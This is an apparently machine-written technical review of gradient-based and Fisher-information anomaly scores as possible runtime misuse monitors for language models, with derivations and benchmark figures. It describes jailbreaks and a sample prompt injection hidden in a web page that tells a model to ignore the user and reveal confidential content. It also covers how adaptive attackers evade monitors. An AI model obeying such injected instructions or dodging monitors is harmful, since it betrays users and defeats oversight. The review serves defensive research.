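# Can gradient-based anomaly scores detect misuse of language models at run time?

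## Gradients, anomaly scores and what a misuse monitor has to do

A gradient-based detector scores an input to a neural network by computing how the network's weights would change if it were trained on that input. Around 2020, researchers began building such detectors to find images unlike those an image classifier had been trained on. Since 2024, several groups have tried related methods on prompts to large language models, hoping to catch requests for dangerous help and attempts to trick the model. Companies that run these models already screen their traffic by other means, so the practical question is whether gradients offer anything these companies could use while the model is answering.

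### A gradient without any training

A neural network is a long chain of functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama-2-7B, an open language model that appears repeatedly in this literature, has about seven billion of them.

PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), the beginner's tutorial for a widely used programming library, describes a single training step. In the forward pass, the network turns an input into a prediction. A formula called the loss compares that prediction with a target, such as the correct label for a photograph, and returns one number, which is larger when the match is worse. The backward pass works from the output towards the input, using the chain rule of calculus to find, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. The gradient is the list of these rates. The parameters don't change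 until a separate piece of code, the optimizer, shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

The tutorial has a toy example with two parameters, a and b, and an error Q = 3a³ − b². The error's rate of change is 9a² with respect to a and −2b with respect to b, so at a = 2 and b = 6 the gradient is (36, −12). At that point, a small increase in a raises the error about three times as fast as the same increase in b lowers it. A gradient norm expresses the gradient's overall size as one number. One common norm adds up the absolute values, which gives 48. Another takes the square root of the sum of squares, which gives about 38.

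Detection exploits the pause between the backward pass and the optimizer's step. PyTorch stores the gradient beside the parameters, and nothing in the model changes until the programmer calls the optimizer. A detector can simply never call it. It runs one input forward, computes a loss, runs backward, reads off the gradient and discards it, and the next user gets exactly the same model as before. (A few detectors take the gradient with respect to the input instead, which shows how the loss would change if the pixels did.)

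### The missing target

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 to 100,000 of them according to Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out. The standard training loss is that sum with its sign reversed:

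loss = −[log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

A text that the model finds predictable has a low loss for its length, and a surprising one has a high loss.

However, a model answering a user has no loss. Krishnamurthy goes through the code of nanoGPT, a minimal teaching implementation, which computes a loss only if the caller supplies targets. During training, the targets are the same text shifted by one token. In deployment, the parameters stay fixed and the model answers the user's prompt using only forward passes. There are no targets, so there is no loss to take a gradient of. A detector's designer has to choose a target, and that choice largely determines what the gradient measures.

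For image classifiers, *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) uses a uniform distribution as the target, which gives every class the same probability and so needs no label. *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) uses made-up labels, deliberately unlike any the network met in training. With a language model, the prompt can be its own target, since each token is the right answer to the tokens before it. The resulting gradient is, up to its sign, the log-likelihood gradient, which is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the prompt more probable. (Statisticians call this gradient the "score", which is different from the score a detector outputs.) Alternatively, the designer can fix a reply. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs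 every prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the loss on that pair, so the gradient describes how the model would have to change to be more likely to agree. It then compares this gradient with a reference gradient, a stored average from a few known unsafe prompts.

The choice of target can reverse the result. Huang and colleagues found that familiar images produced larger gradients than unfamiliar ones when the target was uniform, but smaller gradients when the target was the class the network had predicted. A large gradient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which target was used.

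### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines new data as in-distribution when their inputs and labels follow the same joint probability distribution as the training data, and as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Suppose a network has learned to tell dogs from cats using images in which most of the dogs sat on grass. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is OOD because its appearance is new, although "dog" is still the right label. A fox is more fundamentally OOD, because neither label fits. The network will still answer "dog" or "cat", because its output probabilities must add up to one over those two classes. OOD detection is meant to catch this failure.

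A distribution shift, meaning a change between the data used to tune a detector and the data it receives in use, can be less visible in text. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) contrast Dolly, a curated set of instructions, with ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of prompts that real people typed into chatbots. The mixture of prompts differs, though each prompt can look ordinary on its own. A detector tuned on Dolly and then used on prompts from the public would therefore undergo a distribution shift, even though the language model might handle both kinds of data well.

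An anomaly score measures how far an input departs from a sample of normal ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 1969 definition of anomalies as samples that "deviate markedly" from the rest. As Salehi and colleagues point out, somebody still has to choose a measure of distance and decide how much is "markedly", which requires a threshold. The choice of measure matters because two images can be close pixel by pixel but far apart in a network's internal representation. Gradients are one proposed way to measure the distance.

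### From a score to a detector

Tehabsim and colleagues describe the usual method for detecting misuse, which is to score a sample of benign prompts, choose a tolerable share of false alarms, α, and set the threshold τ at the score that only a fraction α of the sample exceeds. The detector then flags every prompt x whose score s(x) is above τ. The true positive rate (TPR, also known as recall) is the share of misuse that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either.

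To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot TPR against FPR for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Work on images often adds FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. "Positive" means in-distribution in that literature, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts, whereas in misuse detection it is an innocent prompt that the detector flags.

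A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be nearly useless, because AUROC averages detection rates over all false-positive rates, including those no operator would tolerate. Tehabsim and colleagues give an example from MTK, a detector that works on hidden states, the internal values a model computes during its forward pass. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 against one family of attacks that attach an adversarial suffix to a harmful request. At a threshold that flagged 5.4% of benign prompts, it caught 11.4% of the attacks. At one that flagged 7.6%, it caught all of them, which means most of the attacks scored between the two thresholds.

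Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Plotting it against recall gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under that curve (AUPRC, which "average precision" approximates) is another common summary. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how many positive cases the test set contains. If a fraction π of all inputs is misuse, the detector raises correct flags on π × TPR of the traffic and false ones on (1 − π) × FPR, so

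precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is the base rate. When misuse is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the false positive rate is about as small as the base rate. Test sets rarely have such low base rates. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-moderation service, reports precision at several assumed base rates because precision on an evenly split test set is a poor guide to how many of a moderator's flags will be wrong. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows precision varying by more than a factor of ten across plausible base rates while AUROC stays the same, and recommends reporting a range because operators seldom know the true rate. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark of phishing websites, also measured the effect, and every model did worse as phishing pages became rarer.

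### Unfamiliar, harmful and manipulative inputs

"Misuse" covers inputs that may have little in common, and it isn't obvious that an anomaly score measures any of them. A recipe in a rarely written dialect is unfamiliar but harmless, while a plainly worded request for malware may be quite ordinary as text. In the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose to work on cyberattacks partly because harmful requests in that field look very much like legitimate defensive security work, and somewhat like everyday programming.

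Another category is manipulative inputs, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text from another source that is meant to override the instructions of the user or the developer. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of a web page with a hidden instruction to ignore the user and list any confidential content instead. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to applications that paste trusted instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, although current models enforce no security boundary between the two. The requested action may be innocuous in itself, like sending an email, but harmful because the request comes from someone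 other than the user or the developer.

Terms such as "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are not used consistently. The US standards agency NIST has classified jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls a misclassification. An OECD summary of NIST's taxonomy lists prompt injection and "misuse violations" as separate entries. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, so they count a blunt harmful question with no trickery as a jailbreak in their results. Anyone comparing detection rates across papers has to check what kind of prompts each paper tested.

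A detector of unfamiliar inputs can catch misuse only to the extent that misuse is unfamiliar, and experiments are needed to establish whether it is. Comparing prompts' gradients with a reference gradient targets harm more directly, but only harm that resembles the stored examples.

### What a runtime monitor needs

A runtime monitor scores each input or conversation while the model is in use and can block it or send it for review. For a company to be able to run one, the monitor must meet four requirements that good benchmark results don't guarantee.

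A misuse monitor has to raise few false alarms on real traffic. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, refused 0.38% of production traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) say that this rate helped limit the system's use. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false alarm rate was even lower. Research papers commonly report detection at a false positive rate of 5%, which is more than ten times the 0.38% refusal rate.

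A misuse monitor's threshold has to stay valid when the traffic changes. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on Dolly and then applied them to WildChat, where the rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. A change in input length can also make a monitor less reliable. Kramár and colleagues found that probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, generalised poorly to long inputs when trained on short ones.

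A misuse monitor has to work against people who are trying to evade it. Catching published jailbreaks is easier, because the people who wrote them did not have the detector in mind. An adaptive attacker keeps changing the prompt until the monitor no longer flags it. This requirement is probably a matter of degree. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, but Google still deployed probes informed by that work.

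A misuse monitor also adds to the cost of every request. The first Constitutional Classifiers increased computing costs by 23%, which Cunningham and colleagues count as a further obstacle to deployment. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking all traffic with a second language model of similar ability could double computing costs. A probe adds almost nothing, because it uses hidden states that the model already computes while answering. Gradients add more, because they require a backward pass, which is never needed to answer a user, and enough memory to hold the intermediate results that the backward pass uses.

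## What the size of a gradient measures

Huang and colleagues' detector, GradNorm, has a formula short enough to derive by hand. The derivation explains why another group made the opposite prediction about unfamiliar images, and it shows that the best version of the detector doesn't need a backward pass.

### Deriving GradNorm

The last layer of an image classifier receives a list of numbers h₁, …, hₘ, the hidden state that the earlier layers have computed from the image. It combines them using a matrix of weights W and a constant b for each class, which gives one number per class, called a logit:

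zₖ = h₁W₁ₖ + h₂W₂ₖ + … + hₘWₘₖ + bₖ

A function called softmax turns the C logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A lower temperature gives more of the probability to the class with the largest logit.

For its loss, GradNorm uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the uniform distribution and the network's output, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

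D = Σₖ (1/C) log[(1/C) / pₖ] = −log C − (1/C) Σₖ log pₖ

D is zero when every class has probability 1/C, and it grows as the network concentrates its probability on fewer classes. Differentiating with respect to a logit gives

∂D/∂zₖ = (1/T)(pₖ − 1/C)

This is positive for classes with more than an equal share of the probability and negative for the rest, so a training step on this loss would even the classes out. The weight Wᵢₖ affects only the logit zₖ, and does so in proportion to hᵢ. By the chain rule,

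∂D/∂Wᵢₖ = (1/T) hᵢ (pₖ − 1/C)

Every entry of the last-layer gradient is therefore one number from the hidden state multiplied by one number from the output. GradNorm's score is the L1 norm, the sum of the entries' absolute values, and this sum splits into two factors:

score = (1/T) × Σᵢ |hᵢ| × Σₖ |1/C − pₖ|

The first sum is the hidden norm, which measures how strongly the image activates the last hidden layer. The second is the output term, which measures how far the prediction is from uniform. Familiar images should have high scores, so the detector flags images with low scores.

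Suppose a classifier recognises dogs, cats and horses, and an image's hidden norm is 10. If the output is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the distances from one third are about 0.567, 0.283 and 0.283, totalling 1.13. Multiplying by the hidden norm gives a score of about 11.3. If the output is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the distances total only 0.13 and the score is about 1.3.

Huang and colleagues tested each factor alone, using a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The average FPR95 over four collections of unfamiliar images was 71.0% for the hidden norm, 73.2% for the output term and 54.7% for their product. Both factors tend to be larger for familiar images, but the exceptions evidently differ between the two.

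The choice of norm also mattered. Replacing the L1 norm with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, raised the average FPR95 from 54.7% to 76.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that higher-order norms give too much weight to the largest entries. The best norm varied between test sets. Using an exponent of 0.8 instead of 1 cut FPR95 from 61.4% to 33.4% on photographs of textures, but did worse on the other three test sets.

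### Confident answers to unfamiliar images

The score can miss an unfamiliar input that the network classifies with confidence. Suppose someone shows the three-class network a fox and the output is again (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), with 0.9 for "dog". If the hidden norm is 10, the score is again 11.3, and the fox is treated as normal. With the same output, the score would be lower only if the hidden norm were smaller. At a hidden norm of 5 it would be 5.7, and whether that is low enough to flag the fox depends on the threshold.

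In Huang and colleagues' temperature experiment, softmax at a temperature of 1/16 gave almost all the probability to one class for most images, so the output term hardly varied. The average FPR95 was then 70.95%, almost the same as the 71.0% they got from the hidden norm alone.

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) prove in *GradPCA* that for any detector there is some distribution of OOD inputs on which it does no better than guessing. For GradNorm, one such distribution consists of images that strongly activate the last hidden layer and lead the network to a confident wrong answer. How much this matters depends on how often such images occur, and neural networks are well known to be overconfident on unfamiliar images.

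### Larger or smaller?

A year before GradNorm, Lee and AlRegib predicted in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020) that unfamiliar images would give larger gradients. They imagine teaching the new label "car" to a classifier trained on dogs and horses. The network already has suitable features for a photograph of a dog and only has to connect them to the new label, but for an unfamiliar image it also has to learn new features, so more of its parameters have to change.

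They tested this by training the network ResNet-18 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then computed the gradients at each layer for MNIST test images and for images from four other collections. The gradients were much smaller for the MNIST images than for the others.

Huang and colleagues started from the prediction instead. The network usually makes a confident prediction for a familiar image. That prediction is far from a uniform target, so the network would have to change more to match the target.

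Both groups reported data that fitted their prediction, and they could both be right because they used different losses. As Huang and colleagues' own comparison showed, switching from the uniform target to the predicted class is enough to reverse the result. The algebra explains why. When the target is a single class with predicted probability p, the L1 norm of the last-layer gradient is

(2/T) × (1 − p) × Σᵢ |hᵢ|

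In the three-class example, the confident output now gives 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2 and the uncertain one gives 2 × 0.6 × 10 = 12. The uniform target gave 11.3 and 1.3, so the order has flipped.

Using the predicted class as the target also made the detector worse. The scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped heavily, and on SUN, a collection of photographs of scenes, FPR95 was 48 percentage points higher than with the uniform target. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that familiar images tend to have a larger hidden norm but a smaller 1 − p, so the two factors partly cancel, whereas with a uniform target both factors push the score in the same direction.

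Lee and AlRegib used a different loss, binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and their target marks every class as correct. A training step on that loss would raise all the logits together instead of evening them out, so GradNorm's formula doesn't apply to it. Later papers tend to blur this difference by describing both methods as using a uniform target.

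Lee and AlRegib's detection results are also weak evidence of whether unfamiliar images produce larger or smaller gradients, because their detector could learn to use a difference in either direction. It was a small neural network trained on the squared gradient norm of each layer for both familiar and unfamiliar images. It also had the advantage of training on the kind of images it would have to detect. Huang and colleagues repeated the method with random noise in place of real unfamiliar images during training, and its FPR95 on the ImageNet test was 70.2%, compared with 54.7% for GradNorm.

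### Scores without gradients

The last-layer score is the hidden norm multiplied by the output term, so a detector can compute it after an ordinary forward pass. It could also use the two factors differently. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, tested whether the gradient added anything.

The experiments used networks trained on one of three collections of small images, MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of animals and vehicles). Each network had to distinguish its own test images from those of the other two collections, which made six pairs, with 10,000 images from each collection. The experiments compared seven gradient scores, each computed once for the last layer and once for the whole network. The scores differed in the norm, in whether the labels came from a uniform distribution or from the network's own prediction,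 and in whether the averaging over labels came before or after the norm.

One of the seven was a new score, ExGrad. It takes each class in turn as the label, computes the gradient norm, and averages the norms using the network's own probabilities as weights. For the last layer this comes to

(2/T) × Σᵢ |hᵢ| × Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

which gives 3.7 for the confident output in the example and 13.2 for the uncertain one. Unfamiliar images should therefore have high ExGrad scores.

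The table gives mean AUROCs from Igoe and colleagues for the six small pairs and for ImageNet against four sets of unfamiliar photographs. "Energy" is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. It is an older score that needs only the output layer.

| Score | Six small pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm, last layer | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| ExGrad, last layer | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| GradNorm's output term alone | 0.935 | 0.816 |
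| Energy alone | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| Hidden norm × energy | 0.896 | 0.879 |

On the small pairs, GradNorm's output term without the hidden norm scored higher on average than all seven gradient scores. Its margin over GradNorm was modest but fairly consistent, as it scored higher on five of the six pairs. The exception was CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where GradNorm reached 0.995 and the output term 0.948.

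The lowest-ranked of the seven scores averages the gradients over the network's predicted labels and then takes the norm of that average. The average should be zero for every image, because the probabilities always add up to one. The score's AUROC of about 0.73 presumably comes from rounding errors, or from the way the code estimated the average. An AUROC well above 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a score measures what its designer intended.

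On ImageNet, however, the output term alone did worse than GradNorm, so the hidden norm was helping. But multiplying the hidden norm by energy, which also involves no gradient, beat GradNorm on all four collections. Igoe and colleagues raised the average further, to 0.917, by changing the norm applied to the hidden state, but they chose that norm using the test images and say the comparison isn't fair.

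ExGrad, the best gradient score on the small pairs, did badly on ImageNet. Igoe and colleagues couldn't explain why. The cancellation that also affects single-class targets may be part of the reason, because familiar images have a larger hidden norm but a smaller output term. On ImageNet, ExGrad's output term scored 0.799 by itself, but only 0.694 when combined with the hidden norm.

A more recent detector, FOLD, fits this pattern. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) find that curvature, meaning how quickly the slope of a function changes, is higher for unfamiliar images. FOLD computes the curvature of the energy with respect to the hidden state. This curvature is closely related to ExGrad's output term, but adjusted for how much the classes' weights differ. FOLD needs only the hidden state, the last layer's weights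 and the output probabilities, so it takes about as long as a forward pass.

Park and colleagues point out that a large hidden norm makes all the logits proportionally larger, which makes the softmax output more confident and hides the network's uncertainty. FOLD therefore divides the hidden state by its own norm raised to a power between 0 and 1. A power near 1, which removes almost all information about size, worked best on CIFAR, while a power of about 0.2 worked best on ImageNet. Igoe and colleagues similarly found that the hidden norm mostly hurt detection on small images and mostly helped on ImageNet. An operator can't assume that a large hidden norm indicates familiarity without checking this on the model in question.

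### Deeper layers

The criticism can nearly be proved for last-layer gradient norms on a classifier. If the loss depends only on the logits, each entry of the last-layer weight gradient is a hidden activation times the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit. The gradient's norm is therefore the norm of the activations times the norm of those derivatives, and both can be computed from the results of the forward pass.

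For a language model, the last-layer gradient is a sum of such products, one for each position in the text, and these can reinforce or cancel each other. The gradient's norm therefore no longer factors into two terms, but it can still be computed from the forward pass alone.

In earlier layers, the gradient depends on an error signal that the backward pass carries through all the later layers, and no short formula reduces this gradient to the hidden norm and the output. Only experiments can show whether these gradients are useful, and the results so far are mixed.

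Huang and colleagues computed GradNorm separately for different parts of their ImageNet network:

| Parameters used | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 (nearest the input) | 73.5% | 0.764 |
| Block 2 | 74.3% | 0.766 |
| Block 3 | 71.7% | 0.781 |
| Block 4 | 65.1% | 0.851 |
| All parameters | 69.35% | 0.811 |
| Last layer only | 54.7% | 0.863 |

Using gradients from the whole network made the detector slower and worse. This is hard to reconcile with Lee and AlRegib's explanation, because the features that an unfamiliar image supposedly lacks are in the earlier layers. Igoe and colleagues also found little benefit from including the earlier layers. ExGrad had an AUROC of 0.926 with the whole network and 0.925 with only the last layer, and GradNorm was slightly worse with the whole network.

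Igoe and colleagues then tested more directly whether gradients measure missing features. They argued that a network can match a target for one image by adjusting its last layer, without learning new features. Their score, BatchGrad, therefore adds one training image from each class to the loss, so the network would have to fit the new image while still classifying the old ones. If gradients measured missing features, BatchGrad should do better using the whole network than using the last layer alone. The whole-network version did worse, with a mean AUROC of 0.787 against 0.925 for the last layer.

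That gap comes from a single network, which weakens it as evidence. On the two pairs that used the CIFAR-10 classifier, the whole-network version scored 0.505 and 0.502, which is chance level, while the last-layer version scored about 0.92. On the other four pairs, both versions averaged 0.93. The test doesn't support the missing-features explanation, but something specific to the CIFAR-10 network may have caused the whole-network version to fail.

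Some evidence also favours deeper gradients, from images that Igoe and colleagues didn't test. In their 2022 follow-up, Lee and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images with six attacks, most of which add small changes designed to make a classifier fail. At several depths in a ResNet-18, the altered images produced much larger gradients than the originals, while the size of the hidden states changed much less. The gradients therefore contained information that the size of the hidden states at the same depth did not. However, the comparison leaves out the network's output, and Lee and colleagues trained their detector on labelled examples of both altered and original images.

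### Direction, and a theoretical reply

A gradient's norm leaves out its direction, which shows which parameters would change and in what proportion. Seleznova and colleagues' GradPCA uses only the direction. It averages the gradients of the training images in each class and finds the main directions in which these averages differ. For a new image, it computes the gradient, subtracts the overall average, and measures what share of the remaining vector's length lies along those main directions. Because the score is a share, it doesn't depend on how long that vector is. The method works because images of the same class tend to produce gradients that point the same way in well-trained classifiers.

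Igoe and colleagues' results don't rule out a detector like this, but using the gradient's direction doesn't necessarily require a backward pass. In the last layer, the direction can be computed from the hidden state and the output, as the norm can. Seleznova and colleagues also compared GradPCA with a method that looks for a similar structure in hidden states. On CIFAR-100, with a network pretrained on a larger dataset, that method had an average FPR95 of 23.1% and GradPCA had 27.9%, although GradPCA was more consistent across their benchmarks overall. GradPCA also needs a fixed set of classes with labelled examples, and Seleznova and colleagues list extending it beyond classification as an open problem.

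Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, replied to Igoe and colleagues more directly. They accept that gradient scores often do no better than simple measures of the output, and try to give such scores a firmer basis. They argue that for a sufficiently flexible network with unlimited training data, the gradient of the output should be zero on familiar inputs. They also relate ExGrad to another way of measuring uncertainty, which is to shift the parameters slightly at random and see how much the prediction changes. For small shifts, they show that

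average KL divergence ≤ ExGrad × average size of the shift

where ExGrad uses the gradient of the whole network.

Wang and Ji's link between random shifts and a proper estimate of uncertainty holds only if there are far more training examples than the square of the number of parameters. A network with a million parameters, small by current standards, would need far more than a trillion examples. Wang and Ji acknowledge that their assumptions are hard to meet, but argue that large datasets and data augmentation make it unnecessary to meet them strictly.

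They also propose an improved score, REGrad, which gives less weight to the most probable class, averages over slightly altered copies of the input, and emphasises the layers nearest the output. They report that it outperformed existing methods for pretrained networks. The emphasis on late layers agrees with the findings of Huang and colleagues and Igoe and colleagues. However, it also concentrates the score on the part of the network where a backward pass adds least.

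The inequality is a weak basis for ranking inputs, because an input can have a high upper bound and a low actual uncertainty. The bound also gets looser as the shifts get smaller, because halving a small shift halves the right-hand side but cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter. For small shifts, the divergence is approximately quadratic in the shift, with coefficients from the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the prediction responds to a change in each direction.

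## Scores based on Fisher information

A plain gradient norm treats all parameters alike, although some have much larger gradients than others on every input. The Fisher information matrix describes how large the gradient usually is in each direction, so a detector can use it to rescale a gradient before measuring its size. Most of these detectors work on generative models, which assign a probability to the input itself. Language models are generative, so in principle these methods apply to them directly, unlike GradNorm, which needs a classifier.

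### Measuring a gradient against its usual size

Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, measured log-likelihood gradients separately for each layer of two image generators, a Glow model with 1,353 layers and a diffusion model with 276. The gradient norm of a given layer was similar across batches of images, but norms differed by orders of magnitude between layers. The norm of the whole gradient therefore depends mainly on the few layers with the largest values, and an unusual value in any other layer can leave it almost unchanged.

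Suppose a model has only two parameters. On normal inputs, the first component of the gradient is typically about 3 in size and the second about 0.01, so their average squares are 9 and 0.0001. A new input produces the gradient (3, 0.1). Its squared norm is 9 + 0.01 = 9.01, almost the same as the normal average of 9.0001, even though the second component is ten times its usual size. Dividing each squared component by its average square gives a very different picture:

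3²/9 + 0.1²/0.0001 = 1 + 100 = 101

The average for normal inputs is 2, and nearly all of the 101 comes from the small component.

The Fisher information matrix extends this to any number of parameters. If g(y) is the log-likelihood gradient for an input y, then

F = average of g(y) g(y)ᵀ over inputs y that the model itself generates

The diagonal entries of F are the average squares of the components, which in the example are 9 and 0.0001. The other entries are the average products of pairs of components, which show whether two components tend to rise and fall together. The Fisher norm of a gradient g is defined by

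(Fisher norm)² = gᵀ F⁻¹ g

When F is diagonal, this is the same calculation as in the example. Otherwise, the inverse also corrects for correlations between components. If two components each have an average square of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same plain norm, but their squared Fisher norms are about 1.05 and 20. The second is larger because the two components rarely have opposite signs.

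*Large sample tests of statistical hypotheses concerning several parameters* (Radhakrishna Rao, 1948) introduced a test based on this quantity. If the model is correct, the squared Fisher norm follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the model has parameters. A chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom is the distribution of the sum of k squared independent standard normal variables, and its mean is k. With two parameters, the chance of a value above 101 is about 10⁻²². A formula would therefore give the false positive rate of a detector that met the assumptions, without any sample of normal inputs.

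However, the assumptions are demanding. Normal inputs must follow the model's own distribution. Dauncey and colleagues express this by requiring the parameters to be maximum-likelihood estimates, the values that make the training data most probable. At those values, the gradients average to zero over the training data.

The result also holds only for large samples. The central limit theorem makes the gradient approximately normal when it is summed over many independent inputs, and F must then be multiplied by the number of inputs. For a single input, the squared Fisher norm still averages k, but its distribution may not be chi-square.

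Finally, F must have an inverse. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* that it may not have one for deep generative models, because different parameter values can produce exactly the same distribution. In some networks, for example, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the output unchanged. The gradient in that direction is zero for every input, so dividing by its usual size would mean dividing by zero.

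### Why the likelihood isn't enough

A simpler detector would flag any input to which a generative model assigns a low likelihood, but this can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 and found that it assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers in SVHN, which were not in its training data, than to CIFAR-10 test images. The house numbers needed 2.39 bits per colour value and the CIFAR-10 images 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers. A Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

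In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested that the most probable inputs needn't be typical. For example, in a normal distribution over images centred on a plain grey image, the grey image has the highest probability density, but nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away because each image has 3,072 colour values. Their typicality test therefore flags an input whose log-likelihood is far from the average in either direction. For a batch of inputs, it uses the batch's mean log-likelihood, which varies less by chance.

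Le Lan and Dinh (2020) showed in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect model's densities depend on the coordinates used to describe the data, because a density is a probability per unit of volume. Dauncey and colleagues illustrated this by converting 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value, which changed the likelihood by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per colour value. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was about 1.07 bits, so a detector based on likelihood could classify the same image differently depending on how its colours are encoded.

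Dauncey and colleagues prove that the log-likelihood gradient doesn't have this problem. Let T be a smooth, invertible conversion that turns the image x into t. The standard formula for changing variables gives

log p(t) = log p(x) − log |∂T/∂x|

where the last term measures how much the conversion stretches volumes near x. This term depends on the image and the conversion but not on the model's parameters. Its derivative with respect to every parameter is therefore zero, and the two log-likelihoods have the same gradient.

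The proof removes one source of error, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar inputs have large Fisher norms. Bergamin and colleagues give a counterexample, again using a normal distribution with its mean as the parameter. The size of the gradient is then the distance from the input to the mean (in units where the variance is 1). An input exactly at the mean has a gradient of zero, so a detector that flags large gradients will accept it, even though samples in high dimensions almost never fall there. The typicality test catches this input, but it misses a pair of inputs whose coordinates are ordinary in size but all positive. The gradient test catches that pair.

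Bergamin and colleagues therefore combined the two. For one model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and tested on handwritten digits, typicality had an AUROC of 0.831, the gradient test had 0.882, and the combination had 0.937.

For language models, independence from the representation is less of an advantage because a text made of tokens has a probability instead of a density, so there is no volume term to remove. Le Lan and Dinh note that text involves other arbitrary choices, such as how to split it into tokens or which language to write it in. The proof doesn't cover these choices. Changing the tokenizer means using a different model, whose gradients may also differ.

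### Approximating the matrix

Dauncey and colleagues' Glow model has about 44 million parameters, so its Fisher matrix has about 44 million rows and 44 million columns. Storing it would take about 7,700 terabytes, so every practical method replaces the matrix with something smaller.

The simplest option, a diagonal approximation, keeps only the average square of each gradient component and ignores correlations between components. Bergamin and colleagues estimated these averages from training images and compared the resulting score with the plain gradient norm, using five models for each pair of datasets. The table shows mean AUROCs for single images.

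| Trained on / tested on | Plain norm | Diagonal Fisher norm |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.871 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.809 | 0.728 |

Rescaling helped four of the five models on the first pair and hurt all five on the second. The plain norm is also unreliable, since it failed badly for models trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. Bergamin and colleagues suspect that the diagonal approximation gets worse as models get larger, and their CIFAR-10 models had more parameters. Dauncey and colleagues also criticize the method for adding 10⁻⁸ to every diagonal entry to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero. In layers where the entries are usually far below 10⁻⁸, this constant is much larger than they are, so those layers hardly contribute.

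Bergamin and colleagues set thresholds from the scores of held-out normal inputs rather than from the chi-square formula. Their method works even if the chi-square approximation is poor.

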